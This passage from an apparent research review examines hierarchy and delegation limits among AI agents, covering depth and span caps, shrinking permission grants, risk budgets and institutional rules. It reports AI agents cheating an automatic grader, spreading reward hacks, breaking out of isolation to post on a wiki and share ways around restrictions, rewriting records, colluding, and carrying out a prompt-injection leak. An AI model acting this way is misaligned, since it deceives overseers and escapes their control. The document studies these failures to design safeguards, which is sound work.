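Depth and Krackhardt's score do not depend on how many assignments each line carries, but the other measures of command can take the number into account. Suppose each of the six lines in the tree carries ten assignments, and D gives A a single job. Trophic incoherence is then 0.12 instead of 0.43, because the best levels now fit the busy lines well and the single job badly. Flow hierarchy, in the weighted form from the software library NetworkX, rises only from 0.57 to 0.66, because all twenty assignments on the two old lines in the loop still count against it. The weighted version of GRC averages the strength of the links along each path.

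The number of assignments is a crude measure of their importance. An order to attack a company matters more than fifty orders to tidy a file, and none of the formulas can account for that unless the observer gives the attack order more weight.

None of these formulas includes time either. If A directs B on Monday and B directs A on Tuesday, each day's graph has a flow hierarchy of 1, but a graph of both days is a loop with a flow hierarchy of 0. Depth also doesn't depend on the order of events. If B assigned a job to C in the morning and received its first job from A in the afternoon, the depth would be 2 even though nothing from A could have reached C through B.

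The observer therefore has to decide how long a period each graph covers. Mao and Tino used the accumulated record of which agents had listened to which speakers. That suits a question about lasting order, but it would hide changes like those in the July incident, where leadership changed with the project. Separate hourly graphs would show such changes but split any chain in which an agent waited until a later hour to pass work on.

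A missing arrow can change some measures and leave others unchanged. If the log of the tree lacks the arrow from C to G, GRC falls from 0.89 to 0.75. If it lacks the arrow from A to B, GRC falls to 0.39, because A then appears to reach only half of the other members. Depth, flow hierarchy and trophic incoherence stay the same in both cases. But losing the middle arrow of the chain, from D to E, cuts its depth from 6 to 3, and losing the arrow from D to A in the altered tree hides the loop. In a group without loops, missing arrows can make depth look smaller but never larger. They can make flow hierarchy look either too high or too low.

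MacKay and colleagues claim that their levels remain reliable when calculated from only the part of a network near a given point. That would help an observer who has complete logs for one team but not for its neighbours. It doesn't guarantee that the levels would be reliable if the logs had gaps throughout or if agents hid some of their messages.

*An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies* (de Vries, 1995) showed that, for rankings, counting unknown relationships as ties makes Landau's index too low. Deciding each unknown pair by a coin toss instead raises the index, on average, by 6/(N³ − N) per pair. This makes sense for two animals that the observer never saw meet, but in the star it would raise the score from 0.38 to 0.64 by inventing an order among six agents that have none. An observer who finds no arrow between two agents therefore needs to find out whether they had no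 relation or had one that is missing from the log.

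## What limits on delegation between agents have been built or proposed?

Most of the limits that engineers have built apply to the delegation tree. This is the easiest structure to control, because an agent can usually start another only by sending a request to the software that runs it, and the software can reject the request. The simplest limit is a cap on depth. Researchers have also proposed making each delegated task smaller than the one before, allowing permissions only to shrink as tasks are passed down, and tying delegation to risk. These limits can restrain agents that start others, but they do much less to restrain agents that interact as peers.

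### Caps on depth

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that runs AI agents continuously for weeks and caps delegation depth at 3 by default. Its main agent hands work to specialists such as a researcher, a coder and a writer. Sub-agents cannot contact the human operator and can only return a result to the agent that started them. This rule is meant to stop a sub-agent from hijacking the operator's channel, but it also means that a sub-agent that notices something wrong has to rely on the agents above it to pass on the warning. Brady's evidence comes from one copy of the system that ran for 23 days with one operator, so it can't show whether a cap of 3 is safer than a cap of 2 or 10.

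Claude Code enforces its depth limit by withholding the "Agent" tool, which an agent calls to start a sub-agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sub-agent at the depth limit does not receive this tool even if its configuration lists it. The exception is a fork, a type of sub-agent that keeps exactly the same tools as its parent. A fork at the limit still has the Agent tool on its list, but calling it returns an error. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* adds that users can prevent all delegation by denying the tool. This is more reliable than telling an agent not to delegate, because it works even if the agent does not follow the instruction.

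OpenClaw, another system for running AI agents, limits both depth and span. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of 5, which users can lower to 1 but not raise. Each agent can have 5 active sub-agents by default and 20 at most. If someone changes the depth cap while agents are running, OpenClaw adds or removes their tools for starting other agents to match.

### How many agents a cap allows

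A cap on depth alone does not limit the size of a group. An agent with a depth cap of 1 could start 100 sub-agents, making a group of 101. A group with a depth of 3, in which each agent above the bottom level starts four others, has 85 agents (1 + 4 + 16 + 64).

In general, suppose the depth cap is d and each agent can start at most s others. There is one agent at the top, at most s in the next layer, s² in the one below, and so on. The largest possible number of agents is

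N = 1 + s + s² + ... + sᵈ = (sᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (s − 1)

If s is 1, the group is a single file and N is d + 1.

| Depth cap | Span cap | Largest possible group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 3 | 4 | 85 |
| 84 | 1 | 85 |
| 2 | 5 | 31 |
| 4 | 5 | 781 |
| 5 | 5 (OpenClaw's defaults) | 3,906 |
| 5 | 20 (OpenClaw's maximum settings) | 3,368,421 |

With a span of 5, the bottom layer has about four fifths of all the agents, so removing it greatly reduces the total. OpenClaw also limits how much work can run at once, which may keep real groups well below these figures. But its span cap counts only active sub-agents. When one finishes, its parent can start another, so a tree can use more agents over a day than the table shows.

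A strict depth cap can also concentrate control. If a job needs 85 agents and the cap is 1, one agent has to direct the other 84. A designer who wants to limit size, concentration and the length of chains therefore needs separate caps on the total number of agents, the number each agent can direct, and depth. Under any of these caps, an agent that reaches the limit with too large a task has to do all the work itself or return it unfinished.

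Depth caps do not apply to agents that never started one another. In the group of seven described earlier, a cap of 2 on the delegation tree would not have stopped agent E from becoming a coordinator. In Claude Code, a sub-agent that runs in the background can still send messages even when it has lost the tool for starting agents. In the July incident, a cap on sub-agents would not have blocked any of the assignments agents gave each other.

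### Handing over less than the whole task

A depth cap stops a chain of delegation at a fixed point, whether or not the next step would be useful. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) instead propose a rule that depends on the task. The rule is meant to prevent agents from passing an entire task from one sub-agent to the next without any of them doing the work.

When a sub-agent asks to start another agent, it has to state which part of its task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. If it can't name anything it will keep, the software rejects the request and instructs it to do the work directly.

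Suppose a sub-agent has to repair 12 files. It could keep 4 and hand over 8 to another agent, which could keep 3 and hand over 5. The count handed over is a whole number that falls each time, so it must eventually reach zero, and the chain ends there. Ehrlich and Blackman conclude that their system needs no cap on delegation depth.

The argument depends on tasks having a smallest unit. A list of files has one, but an agent could keep dividing an open research question into narrower ones. The rule also allows very long chains. With 100 files, each agent could keep one and hand over the rest, producing a chain of 100 sub-agents.

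The declarations also have to be accurate. An agent could hand over all the real work and declare that it will "check the result". The next agent could do the same, and the task would not get smaller.

The rule does not apply to the agent at the top, to agents that can only read and search, or to an agent that splits its work into independent parallel tasks. Ehrlich and Blackman exempt parallel tasks because a single split does not create a chain. But an agent that receives one of the parts may split it again. In their experience, repeated splitting has not gone on indefinitely, probably because each level worked on a smaller task.

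Ehrlich and Blackman built the rule into Volt, a programming agent. Their main test compared Volt with Claude Code on OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long texts. With both running on Claude Opus 4.6, Volt scored higher at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens (pieces of words), but this gives little evidence about the rule. They also saw no runaway delegation during the evaluation, which is encouraging, though the agents might have behaved equally well without the rule.

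The rule makes delegation less flexible, because a sub-agent that finds its whole task would suit a specialist better can't simply pass it on. The rule also applies only to requests to start an agent, so two existing agents could send the same job back and forth in messages without either of them doing it.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Delegation can also pass on authority, such as the right to read private files or send emails. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with an agent that summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to another agent. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send its most sensitive clauses to an outside address. If the formatting agent has inherited the right to contact that address, it may follow the instruction.

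DelegateGuard gives each agent a grant that lists its purpose, the types of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how much further it may delegate. A program outside the language model checks every action against this grant. A sub-agent's grant can never include anything its parent's grant lacks, and its remaining depth has to be smaller:

data(child) ⊆ data(parent)
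operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The last condition limits the depth of delegation, but no condition limits the number of sub-agents.

Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant below it. Otherwise, a sub-agent waiting in a queue might start running after a human had stopped the job.

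Tran-Truong and colleagues placed malicious instructions in 45 test cases. Two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 cases respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. All of these actions fell outside the permissions granted to the agent, so a correct implementation was bound to block them.

A more realistic test used conversations in which agents could revise their plans after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacks that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and the agents still completed all 45 legitimate tasks. All nine leaks came from a code-review task in which agents had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of this kind can prevent such leaks if it ignores the content of messages, because it cannot distinguish a harmless comment from a secret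 posted to the same place.

A fixed list of permitted destinations stops many of the same attacks, but it can't account for the chain of delegation. In five tests, a sub-agent tried to act after a human had cancelled its task, and in five others it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The fixed list allowed all ten actions, and DelegateGuard blocked them all.

The researchers also gave agents more authority than they needed. Allowing extra delegation depth let no attacks through, but allowing one unnecessary external destination let through 30 of 45. In these tests, agents' permissions mattered far more than how far they could delegate. This is only weak evidence against depth caps, since none of the attacks needed a long delegation chain to succeed.

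The check takes one or two microseconds. The larger burden is writing the grants, which people have to get right for every type of task. An overly broad grant weakens the protection, and one missing permission blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

### Remembering what agents have already done

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external emails can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore uses a memory of earlier actions and a list of forbidden combinations. If the list includes this pair, an agent that has read a confidential document can no longer send an external email in the same session.

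In this system, a sub-agent also gets only the permissions that both its parent and its own role allow. It inherits limits on delegation depth, computing cost, irreversible actions and possible damage, and no later agent in the chain can have higher limits.

Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could. Each resource, such as a database, has a damage score between 0 and 1. Agent i can reach a resource if it has permission and the score fits within what remains of its damage budget:

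reach(i) = all r in permitted(i) with damage(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − spent(i)

A sub-agent can use only resources that its parent is permitted to use. Its spending limit is no higher than its parent's, and everything its parent has already spent counts toward that limit from the start, so its remaining budget is no larger either.

This limits the damage an attacker can do by taking over one sub-agent. But the theorem allows reach to stay the same from step to step, so a chain of eight agents with identical permissions would satisfy it. It also compares agents only along a single chain, so it doesn't limit the total reach of ten sub-agents working side by side.

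All 99 tests on chains of depth 2 to 8 gave the expected result. In a larger evaluation of 609 combinations of a task and an attack, Muruaga simulated an attacker-controlled agent by inserting the malicious action directly, so the results did not depend on whether the model resisted.

| Type of attack | Success without the limits | Success with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data or money | 75 to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
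| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The protection depends on people listing the right combinations to forbid. In a separate test, removing one forbidden pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The limits also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could. All the tests used artificial tasks, and Muruaga has no results from real deployments.

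Permissions that shrink with each delegation limit what a group can do if all its members descend from one agent, because none of them can have a permission that the first agent lacked. But peers with separate origins may have different permissions and combine them. Suppose X is allowed to read secret files and Y is allowed to send external emails. If X passes a secret to Y, Y can email it to an outsider, which neither agent could have done alone.

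DelegateGuard could block X's message if it passed through the monitor, but the monitor can't check channels it doesn't control, such as the message board in the July incident. Muruaga's system has a similar gap. It records each session separately, so it allowed an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another. Two peers in different sessions could divide the work the same way.

### Less authority when the stakes are high

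The right amount of delegation may depend on the situation. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes a number α between 0 and 1 for the share of a decision that a sub-agent controls. The sub-agent only makes a recommendation when α is 0 and acts without review when α is 1. For values in between, the system blends the sub-agent's choice with a standard one.

A neural network learns how much weight to give safety compared with efficiency in each situation, and the system chooses α accordingly. In high-risk situations there is also a fixed cap:

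α = the smaller of the chosen α and α_max(situation)

Sun's planned tests would limit α to 0.70 for severely ill hospital patients, to 0.80 for investments when markets are volatile, and to 0.60 for students who have just given three wrong answers in a row. These limits are meant to keep the probability of an unsafe decision below a chosen level, such as 5%. People have to define in advance which decisions count as unsafe.

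The first version of Sun's paper contains a plan for experiments but no results. One of its theorems states that giving more weight to safety never makes the system less safe. The proof adds little, because it assumes that more weight on safety never increases the rate of unsafe decisions. A system can blend two portfolios, but it is unclear how to apply α to decisions that can't be blended, such as whether to delete a file.

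Sun also uses α to divide responsibility along a chain. Each agent's share is the authority it received minus the authority it passed on. If α is 0.5 at each of two steps, the first sub-agent receives half the authority and passes half of that to the second, so each has a share of 0.25. These shares add up to 0.5, although Sun states that the shares always add up to 1. The formula leaves out the agent at the top, which holds the other half.

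The scheme does not limit the number of agents or the length of delegation chains. It also requires a principal agent to set α each time it delegates, and peers have no principal above them. Even an agent with an α of 0 can make recommendations, which a peer may treat as instructions.

### A budget for risky actions

Wang (2026) argues in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* that starting an agent and letting it act are separate decisions. Agents can explore ideas in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't cause the harm in question. Starting more of them there uses computing power but adds no risk of that harm. The risk comes when an agent asks to do something with lasting effects, such as deploying new code.

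Wang therefore gives the whole tree one risk budget and deducts from it only at that point. Before approving an action, a gatekeeping program must have an upper bound on the probability that the action will cause a catastrophe. It subtracts that bound from the budget and refuses the request if too little remains. A second attempt at the same action requires a further deduction, and human approval does not exempt an action from deduction.

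Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the charges for the approved actions, and let δ be the total budget. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(any catastrophe) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ... ≤ δ

If the budget is 5% and each risky action uses 1%, the tree can take five risky actions in total, however many agents it has. This holds for a tree of any depth, even if the agents' failures are related.

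Charging for actions also leaves more room for exploration. In a numerical illustration without language models, Wang simulated a system that started several candidates and activated the one that looked best. With a charge of 1% for every candidate, the system could start only five. When only the activated candidate was charged, the best number was 14, and the average value of the outcome, after computing costs, rose by 5.75%.

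### When authority multiplies

Wang also calculates what happens without such a budget if agents keep passing authority on. Suppose each agent with authority to act starts m candidates on average, and each candidate receives the same authority with probability s. The *authority reproduction number* is

R = m × s

R, the average number of agents each agent gives authority to, works like the reproduction number of a disease. If each agent starts three candidates and a quarter of them receive authority, R is 0.75 and the spread tends to die out after about four agents, including the one at the top. If half receive authority, R is 1.5 and the spread may never stop.

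Suppose each agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the whole tree is then 1.23% when R is 0.6, 9.68% when R is 1, and 51.86% when R is 1.4.

Making each agent 500 times safer reduces the risk to 0.0025% when R is 0.6, but only to 51.10% when R is 1.4. This is because a tree that grows endlessly will eventually contain an agent that fails, however small the chance for each one.

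These figures assume that failures are independent and that the tree can grow without limit. A depth cap limits that growth. If R is 1.4 and authority can pass down at most three levels, the tree has about seven agents with authority on average (1 + 1.4 + 1.96 + 2.74). If each agent carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is at most about 3.6%. A depth cap is therefore a useful addition to a risk budget, although Wang's guarantee does not require one.

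### Can the charges be right?

The guarantee depends on the charges being accurate, and Wang does not show how to calculate them. An estimate that is right on average can be wrong for the actions that agents select. Suppose half of all requests carry no risk and half carry a 2% risk, and a monitor assigns every request the average of 1%. If the agents tend to delegate the difficult cases, all the approved actions may come from the risky half. Five such actions would use up a 5% budget but carry a combined risk of up to 10%.

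The sandbox also has to work, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents in July did not. Separate limits on computing are still necessary because even a perfectly isolated tree of agents could grow until it used up all the available resources.

Wang proposes a budget for one agent and its descendants. Of these proposals, Wang's would be the easiest to extend to peers, because the inequality does not depend on which agent started which. One budget could cover a whole group if a single gatekeeper controlled every member's risky actions. With separate budgets, 20 unrelated agents that each started with 5% would have a total of 100%, which guarantees nothing about the group.

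## Can rules and institutions keep unplanned groups in check?

Caps on delegation do little to restrain peers, so limits on unplanned groups have to apply to how members communicate and what they gain by working together. Designers can try to keep the agents apart, let them communicate only through open, recorded channels, or give the group rules backed by penalties. Isolation has failed in practice, and open channels spread bad behaviour as well as warnings. The most direct evidence for enforced rules comes from a simulated market with two firms.

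### Keeping agents apart

An agent that can't contact other agents can't take orders from them or give them any. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, recommend a milder form of isolation for the large markets of AI agents that they expect. A barrier would separate the market from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, with a monitor on every channel through it. Inside, firewalls would divide the agents into compartments. For instance, an agent that runs code could not directly call an agent with access to data, but would have to use a slow, monitored gateway.

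They acknowledge a "leakage problem". A market of agents is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, but agents could also escape through any channel that lets it do so. Requiring human approval at each channel may not solve this, because agents could make more requests than people can check.

Isolation at OpenAI failed in mid-June as well as in July. Clark describes a group of OpenAI agents that were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, and that found a way to use their read access to post on an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 posts, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions.

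Agents may also coordinate without exchanging any messages. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated market in which two language-model agents run competing firms and repeatedly choose how much of several products to make. Earlier work on the same kind of market found that such agents can divide the products between them, and so avoid competing, without communicating. A ban on messages would not prevent this, because each agent can respond to the results of earlier rounds.

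Compartments might at least slow the spread of bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Cheating reached 26% of agents when neighbours were mostly linked to each other and 34% when the links were random. This is only weak evidence that compartments help, because the experiment had little power to detect such a difference and the clusters of linked neighbours were not closed off from each other.

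### A swarm of 100 research agents

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a group with open channels in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a language that a computer can check. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for the others to study.

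The researchers told the agents to collaborate and not to cheat, and warned that the system would detect and reject any attempt to cheat. Only the grader enforced this rule. The set-up also made the agents compete, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to the other agents.

The agents solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. One of them then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproved conjectures as proved. In the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out why the grader had accepted them, and copied the method.

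Clark and The Next Web give the same breakdown of how the agents behaved:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and protested or warned others |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the flaw and kept working on real proofs |

The converts had seen other agents cheat without penalty, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Honest work had also become futile, since problems disappeared while agents were still trying to solve them.

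Neither account describes a leader in either camp. The cheats were competing with each other for the same problems, so they were hardly a coalition. They behaved alike because they had copied the same method, and a limit on a hierarchy's depth or span would not have stopped them.

The objectors used every channel they had. An agent called prover-beta audited the library, told three peers that the proofs were fake, demanded disqualifications and said it would stop work until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in its own test but declined to exploit it. It warned the whole group on the bulletin board, filed a report and left. Prover-phi guessed that the experiment was an alignment test and demanded that the organisers reopen the problems. Several objectors and some of the cheats proposed technical fixes.

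None of this stopped the cheating. The objectors' reports went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. The agents also could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 objected and 14 used it. It is encouraging that most objected, but the 14 that cheated were enough to use up the problems.

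### Does isolation drive agents to hidden channels?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that denying agents legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", in a passage that The Indian Express quotes. They recommend giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit.

The experiment could not test this claim because all the agents had open channels. Testing it would require giving the same task to a second set of agents without open channels and counting the hidden channels each set created.

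The OpenAI incidents show that agents can build channels when designers withhold them. They don't show that the lack of an open channel caused this, or that providing one would have prevented the hidden ones. Agents concealing cheating from their overseers would benefit from a private channel even if they had a public one. Successful isolation produces no incident to report, so the known cases probably make isolation look less effective than it is.

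The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that open channels make misconduct visible. The objectors found the false proofs in the same library that had spread them. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed this audit without preventing the cheating. The claim about cheating is doubtful, because without the library or messages, each agent would have had to find the flaw for itself.

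Vaid's experiments show that a shared record can strongly affect whether agents cheat. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and were told not to cheat. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

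People may also be unable to understand messages on a channel they can read. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses steganography, the hiding of secret messages in innocent-looking text. A monitor could reword each message while keeping its meaning, which might destroy the hidden content. But watermarks, which use a closely related technique, have proved surprisingly robust to rewording.

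Records are useful only if the agents can't alter them. Morris (2026) notes in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents in the July incident began rewriting the record to make their past actions look better. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log that agents can add to but not delete from.

The DeepMind study shows that agents can divide into cheats and objectors without anyone telling them to, and The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But one case study can't show how often this would happen with other models and tasks, or whether open channels are safer than isolation.

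### When warnings work

Vaid suggests that the DeepMind objectors failed partly because their warnings came too late. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and repeating the rule. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated if the shared record had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had not. In the DeepMind swarm, the grader had accepted the first false proofs before anyone could object.

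Repeating a warning helped when the record had no labels. With one cheat among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given no warning, 12 when warned once, and 2 when warned twice. The warning's placement also mattered. A note from an honest agent in the record, above that agent's code, made almost no difference.

Reversing an acceptance only partly undid the harm. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat. Many agents will apparently copy a method they have seen work, even if it is marked as forbidden.

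The DeepMind objectors might therefore have needed more than the power to mark proofs as invalid. Deleting the false proofs might have worked better, although Vaid did not test this. Deletion could also have reopened the problems, relieving some of the pressure that led the converts to cheat.

### Rules with penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether enforced rules work better than instructions. They ran their simulated market in three versions: one with no rule against collusion, one with a written ban in the agents' instructions, and one with what they call an institution.

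The institution begins with a public document that no agent can change. It lists the states a firm can be in, the steps between states, the penalties, and the ways a firm can regain its standing. One program looks for evidence of collusion in the market's results. Another applies the penalties the document allows and records each decision. Neither program changes the firms' choices directly, so any improvement must come from the agents' response to the rules and penalties.

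Each version had 90 runs, spread over six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule and 5.6% of runs with the institution. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. This fits the DeepMind study, in which agents ignored a ban once they saw that nobody enforced it.

Such a rule is unusually easy to enforce in a market with two firms, because a program can check from public results whether the firms have divided the products between them. Cooperation is also clearly unwanted there, whereas most groups of agents exist to cooperate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation among the open challenges in this field. A penalty for specialising makes sense in their market but would severely hamper a research team.

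Paglieri and colleagues would give the agents a larger part in making and enforcing the rules. The Next Web traces this idea to Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. In this approach, members help write the rules, and penalties start small and increase with repeated offences. One advantage is that members may notice misconduct before humans do, as the DeepMind objectors did.

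However, a group that can enforce good rules can also enforce bad ones. In July, agents invented holds and vetoes and used them while hacking a company. Morris argues that those agents behaved more like a tribe than a swarm, because they developed lasting shared norms and institutions. Agents may also lack the skills to govern each other as equals. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals when there is no clear hierarchy.

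### Purposes for humans, procedures for agents

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* proposes to divide control between humans and agents according to the type of decision. Its framework has three rings:

| Ring | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Mission, values and each agent's right to abstain from a task | Humans only |
| Standards | Measures of success, governance and audits | Agents propose, humans approve |
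| Protocols | How agents coordinate, sizes of batches and thresholds | Agents, by testing alternatives against each other |

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* proposes that humans should keep more control over why a group acts and leave the agents more control over how. Mistakes about the mission would affect the whole system, whereas the agents can test a new procedure and drop it if it does worse. The framework is still a theoretical model, and the paper leaves testing it to future work.

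Hierarchy is hard to limit here because the way agents coordinate determines who directs whom. In the same paper's experiments, changing the protocol was enough to put one agent in charge of assigning every role. If agents can choose their protocol freely, they can choose to have a single leader. To restrict this, a human would have to move the choice of protocol, or at least a limit on it, into the ring of standards.

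Agents can also cause harm through how they pursue a purpose that humans chose. The agents that cheated in the DeepMind swarm kept the goal of getting proofs accepted and changed only their method. Testing alternatives against each other would not have corrected the cheating, because the grader gave the false proofs full marks.

The right to abstain might offer some protection by letting an agent refuse to take part in something harmful. The paper's agents sometimes withdrew from tasks, but they did so when they judged that they had little to contribute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%, so the right would matter much more with some models than with others.

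### Coalitions and concentrated influence

Tomašev and colleagues worry about a "patchwork AGI", a group of specialised agents that together can do any task humans routinely perform, though no member can alone. They expect such a group to need fewer layers than a human organisation because one coordinating agent could deal with every member directly. If they are right, a cap on the number of layers would miss some of the most capable groups, and a limit on concentrated influence would matter more.

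They propose preventing any agent, orchestrator, owner or collective from gaining an outsized share of power and computing resources. Overseers would inspect those that seek too much, and a tax could discourage excessive accumulation. Overseers could find influential agents by adapting methods for identifying powerful people in social networks and by considering each agent's tools and resources.

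To detect coalitions, Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching for closely connected subgroups that become stable. Agents would deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose it if they behaved maliciously or negligently. If one collective began to monopolise resources, automatic "circuit breakers" could raise its costs, slow it down or pause activity across the market. Tomašev and colleagues don't specify how large a share of resources is too large, or how stable a subgroup has to be before anyone intervenes.

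Removing a coordinator might not disrupt a group for long. When *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* removed the most connected agent from groups of 32, the quality of their work recovered within one round. That is good for a useful team, but a harmful coalition might recover just as quickly.

Someone also has to enforce these limits, which creates a new concentration of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the group of agents itself, could capture the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. They see a need to keep the enforcers accountable but do not claim to have solved the problem.

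Hammond and colleagues focus more on identifying dangerous groups. They distinguish collusion, which is cooperation between agents that people do not want, from failures to cooperate. They also warn of "emergent agency", where a combination of harmless systems can have goals or abilities that none of its members has. They suggest testing models in groups, learning how to monitor and intervene in collective agents, and limiting agents' power to make binding commitments. These are mostly directions for research, not limits that a designer could apply today.

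Several proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on AI systems to check each other. Hammond and colleagues warn that a coalition that included both the checker and the system being checked could defeat these proposals, so they want researchers to test which ones would withstand collusion.

### Should the law regulate models or groups?

An article in Social Europe argues that the European Union's AI Act wrongly focuses on individual AI systems rather than the groups they form. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act concentrates on evaluating each model, testing it with adversarial inputs and reducing the risks it creates. The article compares this to how regulators examined individual banks before past financial crises but neglected the system those banks formed. An agent that complies with every rule can still contribute to a dangerous group, just as a solvent bank can contribute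 to financial instability.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. Each agent may accept correction from humans while the group does not. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) likewise points out that verifying each agent does not assure the safety of the whole system.

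The Act's text only partly supports the criticism. Article 55 centres on the individual model, but it also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's use, which could include its use in groups. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems, so a product made up of several agents might count as one system. The criticism is strongest for an unplanned group whose agents belong to different companies, because no company has designed that group or put it on the market.

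The article also argues that liability law is poorly suited to such groups, since it depends on finding one actor whose action caused the harm. Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that corporate law already treats a firm as a single legal entity and can hold it liable in place of its employees. They suggest creating a similar status for collectives of agents and requiring every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a registered owner. But a firm has founders who register it and records of who works there, whereas a court would have to decide which agents had belonged to an unplanned coalition before holding it liable.

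## How could an allowed level of hierarchy be specified?

There is no agreed standard for how much hierarchy a group of AI agents may have. A rule such as "no more than two layers" means little until its author decides what makes a layer, whose layers count and over what period. The United States, India and Israel have each written rules of this kind for groups of companies. Their experience suggests how to draft a limit for agents, and how agents or their owners might get round it.

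### Six choices behind a number

The easiest relation to count is which agent started which, but the July incident would have shown no hierarchy by that measure. Counting accepted assignments would include the successor's orders but not the agents' vetoes, so a limit meant to cover vetoes has to count them separately.

Deciding which agents belong to the group is just as hard. If the group includes only the agents working on one job for one company, it can miss a hierarchy that spans several companies. For example, an agent at company P gives work to an agent at Q, which passes part of it to an agent at R, which passes it on to an agent at T. The chain has a depth of 3, but none of the four companies has any hierarchy among its own agents. Counting every agent that exchanges messages with a member would make the group too large, because thousands of unrelated agents may use the same search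 service. A workable compromise is to add an agent to the group when it gives a task to a member or accepts one from a member.

A rule that limits hierarchy can fail whether it counts copies of an agent together or separately. If all copies count as one, a coordinator can direct 500 copies of the same helper and stay within a span limit of five. If each copy counts separately, a routine restart can look like a new layer. For example, an orchestrator running out of budget might hand its unfinished work to a new copy of itself. The record then has an arrow from the old orchestrator to the new one, and every agent below them drops a level, although the work has not changed. An agent and its successor can also run at the same time, as the founder and its successor did for a while in July. Two agents that can give conflicting orders have to count as two, even if one regards itself as a continuation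 of the other.

Behaviour also doesn't settle how many agents a system contains. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, discusses a swarm of drones mapping a large area. It treats the drones as many agents if each covers its own part of the map, but as one collective agent if the others take over when one drops out. By that test, the number of agents could change during a flight.

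If only current assignments count, agents could pass a job down any number of levels by waiting for each assignment to end before making the next. Counting all assignments over a year would create many loops in the record, because agents ordinarily change roles in that time.

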